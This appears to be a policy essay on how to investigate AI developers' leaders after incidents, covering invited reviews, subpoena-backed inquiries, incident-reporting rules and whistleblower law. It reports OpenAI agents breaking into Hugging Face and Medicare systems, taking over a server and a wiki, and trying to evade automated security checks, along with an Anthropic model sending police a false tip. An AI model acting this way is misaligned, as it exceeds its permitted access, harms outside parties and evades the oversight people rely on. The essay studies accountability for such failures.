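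The company and the reviewers can agree on an opening question, but the reviewers should decide which leads to follow from there. Some leads will waste their time, but a company under review is badly placed to judge which ones.

Reviewers should also have the final say over their wording. The company should be able to remove only what is on a short list, and an independent person should settle disputes. Trade secrets are a much weaker reason for secrecy here than in a study of how a company trains its models. A finding that "the research director approved the restart after reading that agents had taken over the server" would give a competitor little useful information.

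Finally, reviewers should disclose their funding and any ties to the company, including free computing, shares, past jobs and job offers. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but acknowledges that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens. It also needs their permission to study unreleased models, so it could lose future work if it published a harsh report. OpenAI considered buying another reviewer, Goodfire, for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down, according to a report Mowshowitz cites. Readers should know this before deciding how much weight to give Goodfire's findings.

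If a company refuses any of these terms, reviewers should publish what they asked for and what the company declined, as Transluce has promised to do. If the company won't allow even that, the reviewers should turn down the invitation, because their involvement would give the public more confidence in the company than the evidence could justify.

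## What can public inquiries with legal powers add?

Investigators with legal powers can demand an executive's messages and question her under oath. They can start without the company's invitation, and the company can't limit them to agreed questions. But these powers help to divide responsibility only if investigators use them to ask about leaders' decisions. By early December 2026, none of the public bodies examining OpenAI appeared to have publicly identified who restarted the hacking tests on 7 July.

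### What changes when evidence is compulsory?

The main benefit of legal powers is that investigators can choose the evidence. METR and Redwood Research worked from transcripts OpenAI had selected, whereas a regulator could demand every message about the package server between 5 and 7 July from anyone with the power to approve a restart. The recipient of a subpoena can ask a court to narrow it, but a court can fine or jail anyone who defies its ruling.

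Investigators often start by demanding that a company preserve its records, because they don't yet know which ones to ask for. Fifteen American states told OpenAI to keep its documents, according to The Next Web. After such a demand, a company can hardly call deleting relevant messages routine, and anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation risks up to 20 years in prison. A gap in the records is therefore more significant than it would be in an internal inquiry.

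Lying under oath is perjury. In the United States, knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime even without an oath, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison in most cases. These penalties can matter most to mid-level staff, because they give a deputy a strong reason to refuse if her boss asks her to give a false account of a meeting.

Legal powers to compel evidence work better for obtaining documents than testimony. Under the US Constitution, executives may refuse to answer questions if the answers could incriminate them, but a company cannot withhold its records on that ground.

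### The accident board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) combines its power to compel evidence with a rule that it does not investigate to determine anyone's liability.

The NTSB gets much of its expertise through its party system. After a crash, it usually invites the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union to lend technical staff, who work under NTSB investigators. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers. The parties help collect the facts and can propose conclusions, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the probable cause.

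Letting companies help investigate themselves is an obvious danger. In June 2024, the NTSB disciplined Boeing for briefing reporters about the inquiry into the panel that had blown off a 737 MAX. The board cut off Boeing's access to the investigation's information and said it would subpoena any records it needed. It could discipline Boeing in this way because it had other means of getting evidence, which reviewers invited by a company do not have.

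The same inquiry also showed that legal powers can't produce records that nobody made or kept. In March 2024 the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained to senators that Boeing had not named the 25 people on the crew that worked on aircraft doors. Boeing then supplied the names, but it had no record of who had removed the panel, and its security camera footage had been overwritten.

Victims suing for damages cannot use the NTSB's reports, which give the board's opinion about the cause of an accident. They can still use the evidence behind that opinion, because the bar does not cover the investigators' factual reports. The bar also does not stop prosecutors from charging witnesses or employers from dismissing them.

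For the Hugging Face breach, the natural parties would be OpenAI, Hugging Face and JFrog, which makes the package server's software. OpenAI's on-call responders would also need someone to represent them, as pilots' unions represent pilots, because otherwise managers would choose who explained the advice of 27 June. The NTSB often faults a company's management, but it doesn't decide whether a particular executive deserves blame, so someone else would have to.

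### The British statutory inquiry

Under the Inquiries Act 2005, a British minister can set up an inquiry into a matter of public concern, often chaired by a serving or retired judge. The inquiry can compel documents and testimony. It cannot rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability, but it must not hold back a finding because readers might infer liability from it. The chair can therefore write that a chief executive misled the board, but not that she committed fraud.

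Legal powers let a public inquiry compel evidence. The Post Office inquiry, which examined how the Post Office came to prosecute hundreds of people who ran its branches using evidence from faulty accounting software called Horizon, began without this power in 2020. The main group of victims refused to take part. The inquiry gained legal powers in June 2021. In May 2024, Paula Vennells, who had run the Post Office for seven years, answered questions in public for three days while lawyers confronted her with old emails.

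Such inquiries are slow. By July 2025 the Post Office inquiry had published only the first part of its final report, on the victims' suffering and compensation. The minister also sets an inquiry's terms and can end it early, which is a weakness when the government is under scrutiny too.

### The enforcement agency

An agency such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigates whether someone has broken a law it enforces, and can then sue or settle. Of the three designs, only this one can lead directly to an order against a leader. After a data breach at the delivery company Drizly, the FTC obtained an order that applies to the company's chief executive, James Cory Rellas, even at companies he runs later.

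However, many cases end in settlements in which the company admits nothing and most of the evidence stays private. An agency also has little reason to pursue a foolish decision that broke no law.

| | Accident board | British statutory inquiry | Enforcement agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | What caused this, and how can we prevent another? | What happened, and who fell short? | Did anyone break the law? |
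| Criticism of leaders | Usually of management in general | By name, after a warning | In a lawsuit or settlement |
| What the company risks | Bad publicity, and recommendations it may refuse | Bad publicity, and later lawsuits or prosecutions | Penalties and binding orders |
| Main weakness | Leaves blame to others | Can take many years | Often ends without a public account |

### A review board without subpoenas

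The US Cyber Safety Review Board criticised Microsoft's leadership in 2024 even though it had no subpoena power. President Biden had created the board by executive order in 2021. ProPublica reported that it also had no full-time staff or budget of its own, and that a Homeland Security official chaired it.

The board examined how hackers linked to China had stolen a Microsoft signing key, which can be used to create valid logins, and used it to read senior US officials' email. It blamed "a cascade of errors" and a lax corporate culture, Fortune (2024) reported. CyberScoop's *Cyber review board blames cascading Microsoft failures for Chinese hack* says the board considered the theft preventable. The board traced the culture to "a series of Microsoft operational and strategic decisions" (quoted in TechTarget) that gave too little priority to security investment and risk management.

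The board could get this far partly because Microsoft cooperated and partly because government departments were among the victims and had their own evidence. Microsoft had good reason to cooperate because it sells so much software to the government. Other companies may have less to lose by refusing. The board also attributed the decisions to Microsoft as a whole, so its findings were of little use for dividing responsibility among executives.

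The board was also easy to close, because the next president can abolish a board created by executive order as quickly as it was set up. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved it in January 2025, during its study of Salt Typhoon, another hacking group, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Federal Cyber Safety Review Board Sacked* (2025).

### Who is asking about OpenAI's leaders?

Senator Josh Hawley has asked about leaders' decisions more directly than any other public investigator. In a letter to Sam Altman on 9 September, he asked for internal communications and the reasoning behind OpenAI leaders' decisions (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). He called it "reckless" not to take more drastic action once researchers knew what the agents were doing (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's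 answers to his 16 questions were due on 1 October, but it does not appear to have published any. It told Kapko that it had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

OpenAI could legally decline to answer Hawley's letter because it was not a subpoena. The day before the letter's deadline, his subcommittee held a hearing at which METR's president, Chris Painter, called for more public disclosure of incidents. Hawley argued that AI developers should pay for the harm their faulty products cause, as other manufacturers do. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the senators did not agree on any next steps.

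The inquiry may end when the new Congress begins. Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, will chair the full committee from January 2027, so Hawley, a Republican, will probably lose his subcommittee. Hassan plans an early hearing on AI risks, but CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that her concern is people using AI to plan attacks, which is a different subject from the inquiry's.

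Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman on the same day as Hawley, with seven questions due by 24 September. Blumenthal (2026) asked when the board's Safety and Security Committee learned of the breaches and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations, but not what any particular executive had decided. A date would help show whether directors had a chance to intervene. He also quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that, inside the company, "related incidents have been happening for a while". If this is true, leaders will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the breach, but the quotation does not show which leaders knew. OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered Blumenthal publicly either.

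#### The Australian hearing

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics website run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Government staff noticed the email a day and a half later, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

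An Australian parliamentary inquiry held a hearing on 6 October. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that Kwon apologised, said OpenAI had learned that it was better to give notice "even with partial information", and supported mandatory reporting of breaches. These answers were more substantial than any that either senator had received in public. However, politicians did not get to question Altman, and an Australian parliament has little power to compel a witness in California to appear.

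In November the Australian government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and texts after a senator asked for them. They show almost hour by hour what officials did once the warning email arrived, and they name the official who first alerted other managers. The timeline for OpenAI has only two dates, 12 August and 10 September, and doesn't show who let the four weeks between them pass. Parliament could get the government's messages but not the company's, so the public can judge the officials who received the warning much more easily than the executives responsible for sending it.

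#### The trade commission and the states

The FTC has the power to fill that kind of gap. In October it sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for marketing material, privacy policies, and documents about incidents and safeguards. It also plans to take testimony from both companies' top executives, according to an unnamed source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. It has not published any answers. The requests for marketing material suggest that the FTC may be looking for misleading promises about safety. The FTC could win such a case without establishing who approved the restart.

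California has moved faster. It served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September as part of a wider inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). It sued less than seven weeks later. Lawyers may question executives under oath if the case goes to trial, but the public may never see the executives' messages if it settles first.

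### Which failures must a developer report?

Public bodies rarely investigate events they haven't heard of. The rules on reporting therefore affect which decisions ever come under scrutiny.

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model), and this leads to death or injury.
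2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days from discovery to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

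These thresholds are very high. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to The Next Web, but nobody was hurt and no known estimate of the damage comes near $1 billion. OpenAI would have had to report the breach only if it fell into the fourth category. The agents tried to evade automated security checks, but the company could argue that this did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe.

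Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". These are incidents that lead to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. As The Next Web points out, the duty begins only when a model goes on the market, and the main model behind the breach never did. This gap is especially important because developers often switch off safeguards when they test unreleased models.

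OpenAI sent the European Commission a report on the German wiki its agents had taken over, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. The Commission would not say when it received the report. OpenAI may have believed it had a duty to report, or it may have been acting out of caution.

American federal agencies published a much broader definition in October. Under their guidance, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions without being instructed to and so compromises its operator's controls, whether or not outsiders are affected. A near-miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the guidance in detail. The guidance is voluntary and came out after the events in this table, which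 applies the three sets of rules to the published facts.

| Event | SB 53 | EU AI Act | Federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' message board, investigated on 27 June | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable | Probably a control incident |
| Hugging Face breach in July | Arguable, under the deception category | Doubtful, because the main model was unreleased | A control incident |
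| Medicare breach in June | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable | A control incident |

Only the federal definition would clearly have covered the June alarm, which came while a report could still have helped. An outside official might have asked why the test was continuing, and OpenAI would have had to find someone to answer.

In October, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force set up in the autumn, declared that companies must disclose and repair security incidents, but it did not specify penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Companies are most likely to ignore a duty without penalties when the report would embarrass a senior executive.

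Most deadlines also start when the developer discovers the event, so a company that monitors its agents badly can report an event long after it happened and still comply. Hoefer cites an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Reports should therefore include the date of the event, when any employee first noticed it, and when someone with the authority to act found out. Investigators could use the gaps between those dates to decide whether to examine the company's monitoring or its managers.

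### Should there be an AI incident board?

By 2017, Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, was calling for a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled partly on the NTSB. More recently, GovAI, a research organisation, has recommended that developers report near-misses as well as incidents, according to Hoefer. An incident board would investigate the most serious of these reports.

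To examine senior leaders' decisions, such a board would need a statute, its own budget and staff, and the power to subpoena records and witnesses, none of which the Cyber Safety Review Board had. The law should cover unreleased models and let the board choose its cases. The board's reports should also name the post held by whoever made each important decision. This proposal faces four serious objections.

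**Expertise.** Few people understand frontier models well enough to investigate them, and developers pay most of them far more than a government could. A party system would help, because the developer's engineers could explain their own systems under the board's supervision. But engineers from rival companies have interests too. The Cyber Safety Review Board's vice-chair was a senior security executive at Google, a Microsoft competitor, and someone else stood in for her on the board's review of Microsoft. Like invited reviewers, people working on an AI board's inquiries should disclose their ties to the companies. Some should be former accident investigators.

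A full report could reveal trade secrets or weaknesses that hackers could use. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to make companies publish records of what engineers asked for and what their agents did, according to The Next Web. The board could read everything but withhold the dangerous details until the flaw was fixed, since publishing them sooner would be reckless. As with invited reviews, findings about staffing, deadlines and approvals would seldom need to stay secret.

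A president could use a board to punish a company he disliked or protect one he favoured. Staff at a supposedly independent federal centre for AI safety were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The FTC's chairman also sits on the White House task force, Engadget notes. Fixed terms and members from both parties would help, but the NTSB has both, and in 2025 Donald Trump still dismissed its vice-chair, whose term had not ended. To make it harder for political appointees to suppress a case, a law could at least require the board to open an inquiry whenever an agent breaks into an outsider's systems, and to publish its report by a deadline.

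Politics and self-interest also affect the alternative. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and the committee overseeing their internal teams should meet by 31 January 2027. Signatories could still leave the arrangement if it became inconvenient.

**Overlap with prosecutors.** A board that promised witnesses protection could undermine a criminal case, but without that promise they might stay silent. The White House task force has already faced this problem with incident reports. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian report based on one by Bloomberg, says officials urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report them. Geller's *White House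 task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes the relief as for companies that suffer AI-driven attacks. The difference matters because a victim with reasonable defences deserves leniency more than a developer whose agents carried out the attack.

It is better for an inquiry to protect a witness's own words than to protect the company. During the inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017, the Attorney General promised that prosecutors would not use witnesses' oral evidence against them, though prosecutors could still use documents and what other people said. An AI board could offer engineers and executives the same terms. An engineer could then admit dismissing an alarm, and a court could still use an email in which her director told her to ignore it.

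## How are employees who report failures or assist inquiries protected?

A promise from prosecutors would not stop a developer from dismissing an engineer for what she told an inquiry. Most American employers can dismiss people for any reason that no law forbids, so she would need a law that covers her job, what she reported and the person she told. Many people who work on frontier models lack that protection.

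Protection matters most in inquiries into leaders. Investigators can see what an AI agent did from server logs, even if nobody talks. But if a research director phones an engineer and tells her to skip a safety check, her memory may be the only evidence of the call. The director may also decide her pay, her projects and whether she keeps her job, so she has a lot to lose by describing the call and little to gain. If she stays silent, the inquiry has only the director's account.

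Investigators sometimes fail to protect the employees who assist them. The Washington Post reported that WilmerHale's review of Sam Altman's removal gave employees no way to share information confidentially, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Altman was already back as chief executive when the review began. If the report is right, any employee who gave investigators damaging evidence about him risked him finding out.

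### From exit agreements to the "Right to Warn"

Former employees can't lose their jobs for speaking out, but they can lose equity, as emerged at OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that April, had nearly $2 million in vested equity, meaning shares he had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that to be sure of keeping it, he had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. He refused. After press coverage, OpenAI gave up its threat to take back equity from people who didn't cooperate.

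In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", about half of them anonymously. They said that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws protected only reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies not to punish people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sat on that committee at the time, so employees with a complaint about him had little reason to find it reassuring.

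The law has since met some of these demands. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make contracts that stop employees from reporting certain dangers to the authorities or their managers. But Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that the ban covers only agreements that prevent a disclosure. SB 53 would probably still allow a promise like the one Kokotajlo refused, as long as it left him free to report to the authorities. No American law has granted the letter's most ambitious request, a right to go public.

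### Who is covered, and for what?

A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger that the law shields from retaliation, such as dismissal, demotion or a pay cut. The United States has no single whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers government employees, while federal laws for private companies mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, protects people at publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders.

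The table compares the laws that matter most to AI developers' staff. Its California entries come from the statute's text on FindLaw and from *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI.

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | Whom they may tell | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law, section 1102.5 | Employees | Anything they reasonably believe breaks the law, including SB 53 | A government agency, a public body holding an inquiry, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | Damages, lawyers' fees and court orders, including temporary ones before a final judgment; fines of up to $10,000 |
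| SB 53's own protections | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if it breaks no law; breaches of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with similar duties who can investigate or correct the problem | The same |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders, directors and job applicants, as well as relatives at risk of retaliation | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws | The employer, the authorities and, under certain conditions, the public | Set by each country, including compensation |
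| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a federal bill, not law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law on AI, security flaws, and failures to respond to substantial dangers | Congress, the Justice Department or a manager | Reinstatement and double back pay |

California's two laws together could help an inquiry into leaders. SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, and requires them to follow their own safety frameworks. Breaching either duty is illegal, so any employee can report it under the general law. Suppose a developer publicly blames an engineer for a failure, although an executive had signed a form accepting the danger. If the false account concerns catastrophic risk, an employee who has seen the form can tell the attorney general. The general law also protects employees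 who give a public body evidence that a law was broken, so it covers many witnesses in official investigations.

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation, and must share reports with its officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person. LawAI found that employees need only good faith to use the channel, but need "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger is real to be protected from retaliation. An employee who reports an honest but poorly supported suspicion may therefore have no claim under SB 53 if she loses her anonymity and the company retaliates.

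An employee's warning may achieve very little even if the law protects the employee for giving it. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that doesn't involve a violation of the law.

In Europe, the AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act, most of which took effect in August 2026. If an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, courts must presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. But each country implements the directive through its own employment law, so it would help an engineer in OpenAI's Dublin office far more than one in San Francisco.

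### What happened to the federal bill?

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with senators from both parties. Under the bill, someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could sue in federal court if the department did not act, according to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Employees could not sign away these rights. Sayidali and colleagues add that the bill would stop companies from using employment contracts to force these disputes into private arbitration.

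The bill had not become law by early December 2026, as far as public records show. In late September, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, but the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had not agreed on that bill by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

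Another proposal, a bipartisan package in the House, could weaken existing protections. It would override some state AI laws for three years, and the office of one of its authors said that California's frontier safety law, SB 53, would be "federalized", according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The original draft of the package had its own whistleblower protections, so employees would not necessarily be worse off, but they could lose SB 53's protections before a court has tested them.

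### Four hard cases

Suppose a developer's agents have escaped from a test, and a research director plans to restart the test without finding out how they got out. Four people want to warn somebody.

Neither California law covers contractors, though developers often hire them to design attacks that find a model's weaknesses. LawAI thinks a contractor who worked full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she was an employee. New York's general whistleblower law and the EU directive do protect contractors, and the federal bill would too. Firms that test models are in a worse position, because SB 53 doesn't protect them from retaliation, so a developer can stop hiring them.

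California's general law doesn't protect an engineer at the developer who believes the restart is dangerous but can't name a law it would break. SB 53 protects her only if her job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents and she has reasonable cause to believe that the restart poses a catastrophic risk, with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be enough. Few engineers could make that estimate with any confidence, and a cautious one would say nothing. In New York, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety is enough, even if it threatens only one person. An engineer in a developer's New York office could therefore have better protection than a colleague with the same job in San Francisco. The federal bill has a similar test, which Sayidali and colleagues prefer because federal law has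 used it for decades and courts have not required a catastrophe.

American law is weakest in the case most relevant to AI inquiries, where an employee such as a monitoring analyst reports a failure to an outside auditor the company has invited in. According to Nolan, Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, wrote that California law protects reports to the government or within the company but not to private third parties, and that it probably shouldn't protect those. His view is reasonable as a general rule, since anyone could set up a "safety organisation" and invite employees of rival companies to send it documents. It is less reasonable when the company itself chose the auditor and asked staff to cooperate. The EU directive allows an employer to appoint an outside firm to receive internal reports, so an auditor with that role would count as a protected channel. An American developer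 could give its staff similar protection by contract.

The last person, a researcher, talks to a journalist. California law, as Bullock summarizes it, also doesn't protect reports to the press, and the federal bill covers reports to Congress, the Justice Department and managers. The EU directive protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act in time, usually within three months, or if the public is in imminent danger. The researcher might qualify because the restart is about to happen. He could instead resign first, as the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did in September, and then speak in general terms. He could no longer be fired, but he would still have to keep the company's secrets, and investigators would lose a witness who could show them where to look.

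### Who has to prove what?

Even an employee with a good claim has to deal with an employer that gives another reason for dismissing her. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections were unrelated to the dismissal and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. If the judge or jury in a lawsuit can't tell either, the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof.

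In California, the employee must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal, though it need not be the main reason. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

Suppose an engineer tells the attorney general that her company broke its own safety framework when a research director restarted a test. The day after the director hears about her report, he asks the security team to search her laptop and nobody else's. The team finds that she copied test logs onto a personal drive, which she admits and company rules forbid. The company dismisses her within the week.

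She should pass the first step fairly easily, because the director knew about her report, acted the next day and singled her out. For the second step, the company would have to show how it treats other people who copy logs. If it had caught 12 employees doing this over the previous two years, the result would depend largely on how many of them it had dismissed.

| Dismissed in earlier cases | If she had to prove that the company's reason was an excuse | Under California's rule |
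|---|---|---|
| 2 of 12 | She probably wins | She wins |
| 8 of 12 | She probably loses | She probably wins |
| 12 of 12 | She loses | She may lose |

The burden of proof makes the most difference in the middle case. Eight dismissals out of 12 is 67 per cent, so it is more likely than not, but not highly probable, that the company would have dismissed her anyway. A court would also ask whether the eight had done something worse, such as giving the logs to a competitor.

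Even 12 dismissals out of 12 might not be a sufficient defence, because they show only that the company dismisses the people it catches. It caught this engineer through a search that the director asked for because of her report, and without the report it would probably never have found the logs. She could therefore argue that its reason for dismissing her was not "independent", as SB 53 requires. The company would have a much better defence if an automatic alarm had detected the copying before the director heard about her report.

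The California Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG* (2022) that employees who sue under the state's general whistleblower law do not have to prove that the employer's stated reason was an excuse. Wallen Lawson, who sold paint, had reported that his supervisor told him to spoil slow-selling colours so the company would not have to buy them back from a shop. PPG said it dismissed him for poor performance. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that whistleblowers under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act do not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate either. These rules are fair because the employer holds the records that would show how it treated other employees.

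A final judgment may come years after an inquiry has finished, so the temporary court orders available under both California laws could be more useful to investigators than damages. To get one, an employee needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the rules, and the judge must consider whether the dismissal would frighten her colleagues. The order stays in force during an appeal, but it can't stop the company from dismissing her for conduct unrelated to her claim.

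### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three people. The company did not name them, but they were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

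The dismissals followed a search for a leak. On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation. Its security team suspected the three of telling an outside researcher about the internal design of its models, and asked them to unlock their personal phones, according to the Journal's account in the Hindustan Times. Balesni said the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, who had co-written the outside report on the breach. He denies having leaked anything to The Information. Security officers found on the phones that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three to meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

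Each of them has described the reason OpenAI gave.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher heard | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He was "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean that he had leaked secrets | He never shared company secrets. OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and he removed sensitive details from what he sent |
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR in the wrong way, through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are a normal security precaution |
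| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once |

OpenAI told KJZZ's partner NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Its 9 October statement, as reported by Financial Express, described a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". OpenAI also said that using Signal was not approved but was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that it had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself. That last point rules out the simplest version of the reason Wang says she heard, but OpenAI has not publicly explained what the problem was.

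The researchers published their four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees on 8 October. They denied being the source for The Information and wrote that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and protect open discussion between its researchers and outside ones. OpenAI answered that it strongly agreed. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would have said this whether or not it agreed.

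Both sides accept that the researchers had contact with outside safety groups and that Wang opened an email meant for someone else. Nobody has publicly established what information OpenAI thinks the researchers mishandled or who received it. It is also unclear who decided to dismiss them, whether those people's own decisions were relevant to the breach inquiry, and whether OpenAI has kept other employees who did the same things.

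The timing is consistent with either side's account. OpenAI dismissed the researchers about a month after both the leak to The Information and the publication of METR's report, which had embarrassed the company. All three had recently criticised OpenAI or the speed of AI development. Balesni had written publicly that he thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. OpenAI had tolerated such remarks until then, which counts slightly in its favour, since something other than the criticism may have prompted the dismissals, but a company can also become less tolerant of critics after a scandal.

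Both sides may be sincere. The researchers wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time", which stops short of claiming that they followed the written policy. If people at OpenAI routinely messaged outside researchers on Signal although the rules forbade it, the dismissals would fail James Reason's substitution test, because comparable colleagues were doing the same. OpenAI's case is much stronger if the three did something their colleagues would not have done.

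### Would the law have protected them?

Korbak's and Balesni's conversations with METR and Greenblatt probably had no protection, for the reason Bullock gives. The concerns they raised inside the company were more likely to be protected, because SB 53 covers reports to a person with authority over the employee, and both men's jobs probably made them "covered employees". According to The Indian Express, Korbak wrote that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and that he believed it dismissed him because of those warnings. Balesni discussed a similar concern with a board member and a senior executive.

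They would still have to show that they had reasonable cause to believe there was a specific and substantial danger. A warning that future designs could be harder to monitor may be too general. They would come closer to meeting the standard if they warned that people could no longer check whether a particular model was evading OpenAI's control, because SB 53 lists evading the developer's control as one of the routes to catastrophe.

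If a court accepted that the researchers had made protected reports and that these had contributed to their dismissals, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. It would need to produce the policy, the messages and evidence of how it treated other people. A lawsuit could therefore reveal more than the public statements have, unless the parties settled first. None of the three appears to have sued by early December.

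The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was one of the four groups in the arrangement announced on 16 November. But Korbak told the Journal that his former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. If he is right, employees would tell outside reviewers less, so OpenAI could let reviewers in and still learn less from them.

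### Rules a developer can write for itself

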